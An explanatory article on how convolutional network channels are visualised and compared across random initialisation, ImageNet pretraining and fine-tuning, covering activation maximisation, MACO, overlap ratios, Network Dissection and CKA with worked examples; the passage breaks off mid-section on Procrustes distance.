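# How visual features in convolutional networks differ between random initialisation, ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuning on a narrow domain

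## What are the features of a convolutional network, and which training stages are compared?

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network correctly labels most images in a large labelled collection, usually ImageNet. For *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used a version of ImageNet with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. People who need a network for paintings, faces or medical scans often take one already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on their own images. This has become the standard procedure in art analysis (Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal, 2020, *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks for artistic images*).

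The features of a convolutional network are the patterns its internal parts respond to. During training, these come to include edges, fur, arches and eyes. Researchers compare the features before training, after ImageNet pretraining and after fine-tuning on a narrow domain to find out what each stage contributed.

### Filters, channels and layers

A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network moves across an image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1, 0, 1 in each row could be applied to a greyscale strip three pixels high and six wide, in which every row reads 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9. The left half of the strip is dark and the right half is bright. The filter first covers the nine leftmost pixels, which are all 1, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum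 is 0. One step to the right, it covers columns of 1, 1 and 9, so each row gives −1 + 0 + 9 = 8 and the three rows total 24. The next step also gives 24, and the last, where every pixel is 9, gives 0. The results (0, 24, 24, 0) mark where dark turns to bright.

Most networks then set every negative sum to zero, a step called rectification or ReLU. On the mirror image of the strip, with rows of 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, the sums are 0, −24, −24, 0, and rectification leaves four zeros. The filter therefore responds to an edge that runs from dark to bright, but not to one from bright to dark.

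The number left at one position is an activation. The whole grid of activations from one filter is a feature map, or channel, and the filters that work side by side on the same input make up a layer. A colour photograph has three input grids (red, green and blue), so a filter in the first layer needs a slice of weights for each. Further in, a filter has a slice for every channel of the layer before it. The first layer in the networks of Simonyan and Zisserman has 64 channels, so a three-by-three filter applied to its output has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. In general the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

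$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_k(i,j,c)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *h*<sub>c</sub> is channel *c* of the previous layer, *w*<sub>k</sub> holds the weights of the filter, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is a constant, the bias, which training also adjusts.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of activations, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. In *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a neuron is a single cell of that cube, one filter at one position, and a channel is the full slice for one filter across all positions. Other writers call the whole channel a neuron. Carter (2019), for example, describes a network of "about ten layers", each with hundreds of neurons, which fits the number of channels but is far smaller than the number of cells.

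The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it, and it grows with depth. An activation in a first layer of three-by-three filters has a receptive field three pixels wide. Simonyan and Zisserman show that a second such layer widens it to five pixels and a third to seven. Pooling layers speed up this growth. They shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so each later step across the grid covers more of the original image. Early layers, near the input, can therefore respond only to small local patterns, while late layers, near the classification output, can respond to arrangements that fill the image. Middle layers lie in between, and studies draw the boundaries in slightly different places.

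### The networks that recur

Four designs appear often in this literature. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) built a method for labelling channels with human concepts and applied it to all four.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Two years later, Simonyan and Zisserman built the VGG family of networks, which use three-by-three filters throughout. The best-known versions are 16 and 19 layers deep.

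*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Its Inception modules apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters to the same input in parallel and join the resulting channels into one output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which has shortcut connections that add the input of a block of a few layers to the block's output. With these shortcuts, He and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet and one of 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images.

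Many of the pictures come from InceptionV1, which has nine modules. Szegedy and colleagues label them 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b; visualisation studies write "mixed4d" for module 4d. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers, the number with weights along a path from input to output, whereas *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020) counts every convolution separately and gets 57 convolutional layers with 7,280 channels. Its module names also run one letter ahead, so its Mixed_4e is 4d in the original paper.

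The receptive field is less well defined than in VGG because the parallel filters differ in size. The filter sizes and steps that Szegedy and colleagues list imply that a three-by-three filter in mixed4d draws on a window of 75 pixels if the signal has passed only through the one-by-one filters of the earlier modules, and of 331 pixels if it has passed through the five-by-five ones. The input image is only 224 pixels wide, so a channel in the middle of the network can in principle depend on the entire picture. Most channels seem to use less. When Szabó and colleagues made synthetic images that strongly activate single channels, the images showed repeating patterns with periods from 4 to about 120 pixels, which varied considerably even within a layer.

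More accurate networks soon overtook InceptionV1, but researchers kept using it for visualisation studies, chiefly because its channels yield legible pictures. The standard measure of accuracy is the top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is missing from the network's five best guesses. He and colleagues list 6.66% for the InceptionV1 entry to the 2014 ImageNet competition and 3.57% for their own winning entry a year later; both entries combined several networks. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes InceptionV1's neurons as "unusually semantically meaningful" and says that the reason was still under investigation. Two years later, Szabó and colleagues still considered it the best option for easily interpreted pictures and knew of no explanation.

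Habit and convenience also influenced the choice of network. *Feature Visualization* came with pictures of every channel in the network and an open-source library, Lucid, which Gonthier and colleagues later used in their study of paintings and Szabó and colleagues used in their study of faces. The network is also small, at about 7 million weights. But because researchers picked it partly for its legibility, the readability of its channels is weak evidence of how readable those of VGG or ResNet would be.

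### Three stages and two controls

A randomly initialised network has its full architecture and random weights, but has not been trained. It can already turn an image into activations, but no image has influenced its filters. Simonyan and Zisserman drew their random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01 and set the biases to zero. They at first had trouble training their deeper ImageNet networks, so they trained an 11-layer network from random weights and copied seven of its layers into the deeper ones as a starting point. They later found that a better method of random initialisation made this unnecessary.

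Pretraining on ImageNet comes next. At each step the network processes a batch of photographs (256 for VGG). The training program compares the outputs with the correct labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. VGG took 370,000 steps, or 74 passes through the collection, which took two to three weeks on a machine with four graphics processors.

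Fine-tuning continues the same process on the target domain, the narrow set of images and labels the network is meant for. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet class, so it is replaced by a new layer with random weights and one output per class of the new task. The earlier layers start from their ImageNet weights. For their main experiments, Gonthier and colleagues used RASTA, a collection of 80,000 artworks in 25 styles. Szabó and colleagues used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 pictures of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, and two much smaller sets, one of flowers and one of cats and dogs.

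"Fine-tuning" covers a range of procedures, and their differences matter when comparing how much change each study finds. Some experimenters update every layer, as Szabó and colleagues did, while others freeze part of the network by holding its weights fixed. Learning rates also vary. In one setting, Gonthier and colleagues trained the new layer at a rate of 0.01 and the pretrained layers at 0.001, and in another they lowered both rates tenfold. A small rate and a short run limit how much the pretrained filters can change, whatever the target images look like.

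The comparison of the three stages needs controls to show how much performance on the target domain depends on ImageNet pretraining. One is "off-the-shelf" use, in which the experimenter freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new classifier on its last features. The resulting accuracy measures how well the ImageNet features serve the new task without adaptation. On RASTA it was 31%, against 55% after fine-tuning. The gap suggests that changes inside the network helped, although Gonthier and colleagues suspect that the new classifier was also too small for the task.

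In training from scratch, the same architecture starts from random weights and learns only from the target images, so any feature it shares with the fine-tuned network must have a source other than ImageNet. This control is seldom perfectly matched. Gonthier and colleagues trained their from-scratch network for up to 200 passes through the data, with random cropping of the images, while the fine-tuned networks had at most 20 passes and no cropping. They needed the longer training to get a reasonable result. They also trained a network whose early layers were copied from an ImageNet-trained network and frozen, while the rest started at random. This shows what the later layers can learn from paintings when the early ones are already trained.

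### Why a channel keeps its identity

Gonthier and colleagues followed individual channels through several fine-tunings, including channel 52 of the 3 × 3 filters in the mixed4d module. The module has 288 such filters. Each takes input from 144 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 144 = 1,296 weights, and it produces a 14 × 14 map of activations. Fine-tuning starts from the weights learned on ImageNet and adjusts them in small steps, without reordering the filters. Channel 52 can therefore be compared directly before and after fine-tuning to see what has changed.

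This is identity by descent, and it does not guarantee that the channel will keep responding to the same thing. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same channel can also give different results, as when channel 52 came to respond to buildings in one run and to colourful flowers in another. A channel's behaviour can change even when its own weights do not, because the layers that feed it have changed.

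Two networks that start from separate random weights have no such correspondence. Suppose a layer contains a channel A for edges and a channel B for green patches, and a filter in the next layer multiplies A by 2 and B by −1. If the positions of A and B are swapped, along with the 2 and the −1, every output of the network stays the same, so the order of the channels is arbitrary. The 288 filters in that one branch of mixed4d can be arranged in more than 10<sup>584</sup> orders without changing what the network computes. The random starting weights determine which position ends up with the edge detector, and a second network might have no matching detector or might spread edge detection across several channels.

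Channels can lack a direct counterpart even between two versions of one architecture trained on the same data. Szabó and colleagues used a variant of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, an extra step that rescales the output of each channel during training. They note that, as a result, their channels do not correspond directly to those in the Activation Atlas, the published map of InceptionV1's features that Carter describes.

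Researchers can compare a fine-tuned network channel by channel with the ImageNet-pretrained network it started from, and a network trained from scratch with its own random initialisation. But channels with the same number don't correspond between the fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch, so researchers have to compare whole layers or search for channels that behave alike.

These comparisons are meant to show whether fine-tuning on a narrow domain preserves, alters or replaces the features a network learned in pretraining. A channel that responded to arches in photographs may respond to the same arches in paintings. A detector for animal faces, which are common in ImageNet, may shift towards human faces. Other channels may come to respond to patterns that look nothing like what they responded to before. This determines whether published pictures of ImageNet channels still describe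 a network after fine-tuning on X-rays, and which layers an engineer can freeze with little loss of accuracy. Classification accuracy can't distinguish these outcomes, because a network could reach the same score through any of them, or through different ones in different channels.

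## How is a picture of what a channel detects made?

The simplest way to picture what a channel detects is to display its weights, but this works only in the first layer. There, a filter's slices correspond to red, green and blue, so rescaling its weights to the range of pixel values turns it into a small colour image. The edge filter with −1, 0, 1 in each row becomes a black, a grey and a white column, showing the dark-to-bright edge it detects.

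The resemblance has a mathematical reason. Leaving aside the bias and rectification, the filter's response to an image patch *p* is the dot product

$$w\cdot p=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. Among all patches of equal overall strength ‖*p*‖, the one that gives the largest response has θ = 0, which makes it a scaled copy of the filter.

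Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used such displays to find faults in AlexNet. Its 11 × 11 filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. Zeiler and Fergus switched to 7 × 7 filters and moved them across the image two pixels at a time instead of four, and the network classified images more accurately.

From the second layer on, a filter's slices correspond to the previous layer's channels instead of colours. A large weight in slice 17 means only that the filter responds more strongly when channel 17 detects its feature at that position. Rectification and pooling also come between the image and the deeper filters, so the formula above no longer gives the preferred image, and researchers have to search for it.

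### Activation maximisation

The usual search is activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009. It looks for the image *I* with the highest value of

$$A_k(I)-\lambda R(I),\qquad A_k(I)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$$

Here *A*<sub>k</sub> is the mean activation of channel *k* over its *N* positions, *R* is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search starts from an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network as far as the chosen layer, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the total, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

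$$I_{t+1}=I_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial}{\partial I_t}\big(A_k(I_t)-\lambda R(I_t)\big)$$

The step size is ε. The calculation is the same as in training, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. It finds a local maximum, which is an image that no small change improves, though a very different image may be better.

Without the penalty, the result is usually noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. According to *Feature Visualization*, careful tuning of the step size doesn't help, and the cause is only partly understood, though pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time seem to be important. Max pooling, for instance, passes the gradient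 back only to the position that held the largest value, so neighbouring pixels receive very different corrections, and a checkerboard pattern builds up in the gradient and then in the image.

The oldest remedies for noise use a penalty. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise increases the penalty. Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, and the picture may be too smooth for a channel that detects fine texture.

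### Waves, shifts and rotations

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to ripples a pixel or two wide. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimiser adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The image is

$$I=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s\odot z)$$

where *z* holds the adjustable strengths, *s* is a fixed scale that boosts the broad waves, and 𝓕<sup>−1</sup> turns waves back into pixels. A step of a given size in *z* now changes broad shapes more than ripples. Ripples can still grow if the gradient pushes for them consistently, so fine texture has a better chance of surviving than under blurring.

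Colour needs its own correction, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and ran the optimisation along three uncorrelated colour axes instead. The resulting pictures developed faster and looked much better to them, though they warned that fair comparisons between settings are hard. They also could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead to different maxima.

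The other main remedy is to move the image before each step. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Static that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the channel after a one-pixel shift, while an eye or a patch of fur still activates it. The recipe ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts.

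### Generators trained on real images

A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image resembling ImageNet photographs. The optimiser adjusts the code, so each adjustment changes the whole picture coherently.

Szabó and colleagues applied the idea to the last convolutional layer of their face classifier, using StyleGAN2, a generator of photorealistic faces. They searched for

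$$w^*=\arg\max_{w}\; A_k\big(\mathrm{downscale}(G(w))\big)-\lambda\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2$$

In this formula, *w* is the generator's code rather than a filter's weights, *G*(*w*) is the face the generator produces from that code, and *ŵ* is the average code. The search starts from *ŵ*, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between *w* and *ŵ*. With a large λ the faces stay typical, and with a small λ they become caricatures.

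The generator makes the pictures more realistic, but it can also make them misleading. When the researchers damaged a channel by reversing the sign of more and more of its largest weights, the search eventually could not leave *ŵ*, but the output was still a believable face. Some traits that appeared in run after run, such as the person's gender, turned out to come from the optimisation. The researchers noticed this because they had made a second picture of each channel without a generator. A face generator is unsuitable for comparing stages, since it would produce a face even for an ImageNet channel that detects arches.

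### Pictures taken from real images

Instead of synthesising an image, one can run many real images through the network and keep those that activate the channel most, called maximal activation images. Many studies display the top nine. Studies that compare training stages use larger sets, such as the top 100, and count how many images remain in the set after training (the overlap ratio).

Real images contain more than the pattern that activates the channel. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a channel responds to a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch matters. The nine images that activate the channel most may also all show the same thing, even if the channel detects several.

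Zeiler and Fergus addressed the first problem with a deconvolutional network, which traces an activation back to the pixels that caused it. They pass an image through the network, keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero. Then they undo the layers one at a time. To reverse pooling, they put each value back at the position of the maximum, which they recorded during the forward pass. They rectify the result and apply the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to project the signal onto the layer below. This produces a faint version of the original image in which only the relevant structures stand out. The image patches for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

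Because the recorded positions come from one photograph, a projection shows what in that photograph activated the channel, not what the channel responds to in general. This can mislead anyone who follows a channel through training. Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activation at successive points in training and saw the picture change suddenly when a different photograph began to produce the strongest activation.

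### Magnitude-constrained optimisation

The 2017 recipe works well on InceptionV1 and much less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, an image network without convolutional layers. The resulting images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies, which appear as fine ripples, than ImageNet photographs have. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

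Their method, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises the phases φ alone:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[A_k\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

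where τ is a random transformation and 𝒟 the set of natural images. The noise can't take over, because the fine ripples have a fixed share of the energy. There is no λ to choose, and two transformations are enough: added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

In a test on ImageNet classes, with images made from a version of ResNet, VGG-16 assigned 90% of the MACO images to the intended class, against 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. The MACO images were only slightly closer to real photographs on a standard measure of distance, scoring 313 against 318. More natural images also activate the network less. For one transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the activation of the target class from 5.05 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of that class.

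These scores apply only to class outputs, so the evidence for MACO in hidden channels is how the pictures look. Fel and colleagues concede that some features, including spurious ones, may need an image whose spectrum is unlike that of natural photographs. For a network fine-tuned on X-rays, taking the magnitudes from ImageNet would give the pictures the texture statistics of photographs, while taking them from X-rays would alter the pictures even if fine-tuning had changed no channel.

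### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 recipe is still widely used for convolutional networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) optimised images in the Fourier domain with random transformations, for a fixed 1,000 steps, to picture channels of MobileNet and ResNet50V2. *Probing the Probes* (2025) kept the default rotations, scalings and crops to picture directions in a layer that combine several channels. *SALVE* (2025) combined random transformations with the older penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

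Work on narrow domains follows the same pattern. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) used basic activation maximisation on the first two filters of each layer in a small network that counts bacterial colonies. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) used Fourier optimisation and added a penalty on bright pixels to produce dark backgrounds, so those backgrounds are weak evidence about what the network learned.

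Researchers have changed the unit they picture more than the optimiser they use. To separate patterns that share one channel, many now train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) made MACO images of the parts of a network that contributed most to a prediction. They used top-1 accuracy to measure how well the images preserved the evidence for the prediction. Adding an autoencoder lowered this accuracy from 0.92 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but raised it from 0.11 to 0.99 for a vision transformer. Single channels still seem reasonable to picture in a convolutional network.

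Other new methods use real images in the search again. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that maximising activation encourages a pattern to repeat endlessly, and that both MACO and the 2017 recipe produce this repetition on ResNet-50. Their method selects real image patches that strongly activate the target channel, then optimises an image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches. This takes two to three minutes per picture of a hidden channel and adds a new setting to control, the choice of reference patches.

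Generators have also become stronger. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, produces a picture that activates the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can carry only part of what a feature encodes. They guide the generator by the activation itself, so that it samples images with probability proportional to

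$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* as a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the activation and β sets the strength of the guidance. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and a larger β favours stronger activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and the old difficulty of separating the generator's contribution from the network's remains.

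### Settings that must stay fixed between stages

Any of these choices can change a picture while the channel stays the same, so a comparison between training stages has to hold them constant. The starting noise is the easiest to hold constant, and Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often lead to similar images. The random shifts and rotations also need a fixed seed. It is more careful to repeat the search from the same few seeds at every stage. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which pictures features inside an image generator, uses five seeds for each feature.

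The number of steps matters because the search rarely finishes. In *Feature Visualization*, the images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially. Step size can matter too. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) explains that when a search starts from a photograph, a step size suited to starting from noise can send the image far off course early, and it never returns.

The image can be optimised to increase either the channel's average activation or its activation at a single central position. Using the average favours images that repeat the pattern everywhere, whereas the activation at the central position depends only on what falls inside its receptive field. Szabó and colleagues tried both and chose the average because it gave better pictures. Switching targets between training stages could turn a picture of one eye into a picture of many, even if the channel itself had not changed.

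The same regularisation weight λ can have a weaker effect after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning doubles all the activations of a channel without changing which images it prefers. Maximising 2*A*<sub>k</sub> − λ*R* gives the same image as maximising *A*<sub>k</sub> − (λ/2)*R*, so regularisation is half as strong and the picture may look busier. Pictures made at several values of λ would reveal this effect.

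A more basic mistake is to scale the input wrongly. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes pixel values from roughly −128 to 128. If an optimiser supplied values from 0 to 1 without converting them, even its strongest contrast would cover less than half a percent of that range.

Szabó and colleagues' network uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel's output, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. In evaluation mode the mean and deviation are stored averages from training, while in training mode they come from the current batch. If that batch is a single image, the normalised channel's average always equals its offset, so a search that maximises this average before rectification has no gradient to follow. Evaluation mode avoids the problem, provided each stage keeps its own stored averages.

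A change in how a picture is made can look like a change in the feature, as channel 143 of the mixed4a module in InceptionV1 shows. With the plain objective, *Feature Visualization* gives a picture with two eyes and downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. The real images that activated the channel, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, broadly confirmed that it detects this texture. A reader who was told that the first picture came from before fine-tuning and the others from after it would have concluded that a dog-head detector had become a fur detector, even though the weights were the same.

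## How can a channel or layer be compared before and after training?

A picture of a channel depends on the settings of the search that produced it, and someone has to judge whether two pictures differ. Numerical measures avoid some of these problems. Researchers can use overlap ratios and concept labels to compare a single channel before and after fine-tuning, and similarity scores to compare whole layers, even between networks trained separately.

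### A channel's strongest images

Gonthier and colleagues ranked 70,000 training paintings by how strongly each one activated a given channel and kept the top 100. They did this with the ImageNet weights and again with the fine-tuned weights. The overlap ratio is the share of images that appear in both sets:

$$O_k=\frac{\big|T_k^{\text{before}}\cap T_k^{\text{after}}\big|}{100}$$

where *T*<sub>k</sub> is the top 100 of channel *k* at each stage.

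If the later set were a random draw, each of its 100 images would have a 100 in 70,000 chance of belonging to the earlier one, so the two sets would share 0.14 images on average. About 13% of such pairs would share at least one image, and fewer than one in a million would share five, so even a 5% overlap is far above chance. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets and of the collection. It is 14 images, or 1.4%, for the top 1,000 paintings, and 1.7 images for the top 100 in a collection of 6,000.

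Two unrelated channels that both respond to strong contrast would also share more images than expected by chance. The overlap between different channels of the same layer is therefore a stricter baseline than chance.

A low overlap is harder to interpret than a high one, because the channel may still detect the same feature. Suppose a channel detects arches, and 2,000 of the paintings contain one. If fine-tuning only reordered those 2,000 randomly, the two top 100s would share about five images, even though every image in both showed an arch. The ratio is therefore best read alongside the images. Gonthier and colleagues noticed that the optimised images also seemed to change more for channels with a low overlap, but they left the connection for further study.

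Class entropy measures how far the top 100 concentrates on a few classes of the target domain:

$$E_k=\frac{-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 C}$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of the top 100 images that belongs to class *c*, and *C* is the number of classes. A value of 0 means all the images come from one class, and 1 means they are spread evenly across the classes.

Suppose a collection has 25 styles, and the top 100 images for a channel are 60 Baroque, 20 Rococo and 20 Romantic paintings. The entropy is 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits. The maximum is log<sub>2</sub> 25 = 4.64 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.30. A random draw of 100 images would give about 0.96 if the styles were equally common, and less if a few styles dominated the collection.

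The entropy would still be 0.30 if fine-tuning replaced the 60 Baroque paintings with 60 Cubist ones. It also depends on the labels rather than on what the paintings show, so a channel that responds only to blue drapery can have high entropy because painters of many periods painted it.

### Labelling a channel with a concept

Network Dissection, the labelling method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a fixed vocabulary from Broden, an image collection with 1,197 labelled concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

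The program runs every Broden image through the network and collects the channel's activations at all positions. It then finds the threshold *T*<sub>k</sub> that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. Next, it enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and keeps the region where the value reaches the threshold. This region is the channel's mask, *M*<sub>k</sub>. The score for a concept *c* with labelled regions *L*<sub>c</sub> is the intersection over union:

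$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images *x* that have at least one label of the same category as *c*. If a channel's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, horses cover 20,000 and 3,000 pixels belong to both, the union is 27,000 pixels and the score is 0.11. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the channel is named after the highest-scoring one.

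The cut-off is low. If the mask and the labelled regions are equal in area, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to meet it. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. The label of a single channel is less stable. It can disappear because the channel's score fell from 0.041 to 0.039, or change because two concepts with similar scores swapped ranks.

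The 0.5% threshold also limits the scores of very common concepts. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, all of them within such a colour, scores only about 0.055. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the pixels, even a channel that responds only to that colour would miss the cut-off.

Zhou and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels by showing paid raters the image patches that activated a channel most strongly and asking whether the label described them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters approved the labels in 71% of votes, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. If an early channel's label changes after training, that is therefore weak evidence that the channel itself has changed.

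The method also depends on which concepts Broden labels. A channel that detects anything else scores poorly, however consistent its responses are. If fine-tuning on X-rays turned a fur detector into a detector for a sign of disease that Broden doesn't label, the channel would seem to no longer detect anything specific. A researcher could avoid this by adding labelled regions from the target domain, but for medical scans, experts would have to draw them.

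### Comparing layers with CKA

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The same *n* images go through both networks. The activations of one layer form a table *X* with a row for each image and a column for each channel, and those of the other layer form a table *Y*. After subtracting each column's mean, one can measure how similar two images are within a layer by taking the dot product of their rows. Doing this for every pair of images gives an *n* × *n* table of similarities for each layer, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A shorter formula gives the same number:

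$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every channel of one layer and every channel of the other.

Gonthier and colleagues saved computation by averaging each feature map to a single number. For the 288 three-by-three filters in mixed4d, this gives a table with 288 columns instead of 14 × 14 × 288 = 56,448. The drawback is that the score doesn't change if a channel starts responding with the same average strength in a different part of the image.

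CKA can also stay at its maximum while every channel changes. Suppose a layer has two channels, and training makes them swap roles:

| Image | Channel 1 before | Channel 2 before | Channel 1 after | Channel 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round arch | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pointed arch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smiling face | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Serious face | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Every column has a mean of 2. Subtracting it turns channel 1 before training into 3, 1, −2, −2 and channel 2 into −2, −2, 3, 1. Each has a dot product of 18 with itself and −16 with the other, so the squared entries of *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* add up to 324 + 256 + 256 + 324 = 1,160. The swap only rearranges the entries, so the squares in *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* and *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y* also add up to 1,160. CKA is therefore 1,160 / (√1,160 × √1,160) = 1. But the two images that activate channel 1 most are arches before training and faces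 afterwards, so their overlap is zero. The overlap is also zero for channel 2.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a clean swap, but it can mix channels. CKA stays the same under any rotation of a layer's activations, yet Zhou and colleagues found that a random rotation removes most of the layer's concept labels. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that pictures of single channels made before fine-tuning still apply afterwards.

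Kornblith and colleagues wanted this invariance because the order of channels is arbitrary in separately trained networks. They argued against ignoring every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions more than others. They proved that a measure that ignores all of these transformations gives the same score for all full-rank layers with at least as many units as there are images. Convolutional layers are often that wide, since each position can count as a unit.

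"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also tests whether similarity measures can find matching layers. It compares ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations, and looks for the layer in another copy that is most similar to a given layer. This was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the most correlated combinations of channels.

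### Doubts about CKA and the alternatives

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Suppose the activations vary along eleven uncorrelated directions (principal components), one with variance 10 and ten with variance 1. Deleting the ten small components removes half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and the remainder is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{10^2+10\times 1^2}}\approx 0.95$$

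Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this effect in the language model BERT. They deleted components from the last layer, smallest first, until its CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two networks with different random initialisations. They had to delete 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

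In the same test, the orthogonal Procrustes distance did better. It rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

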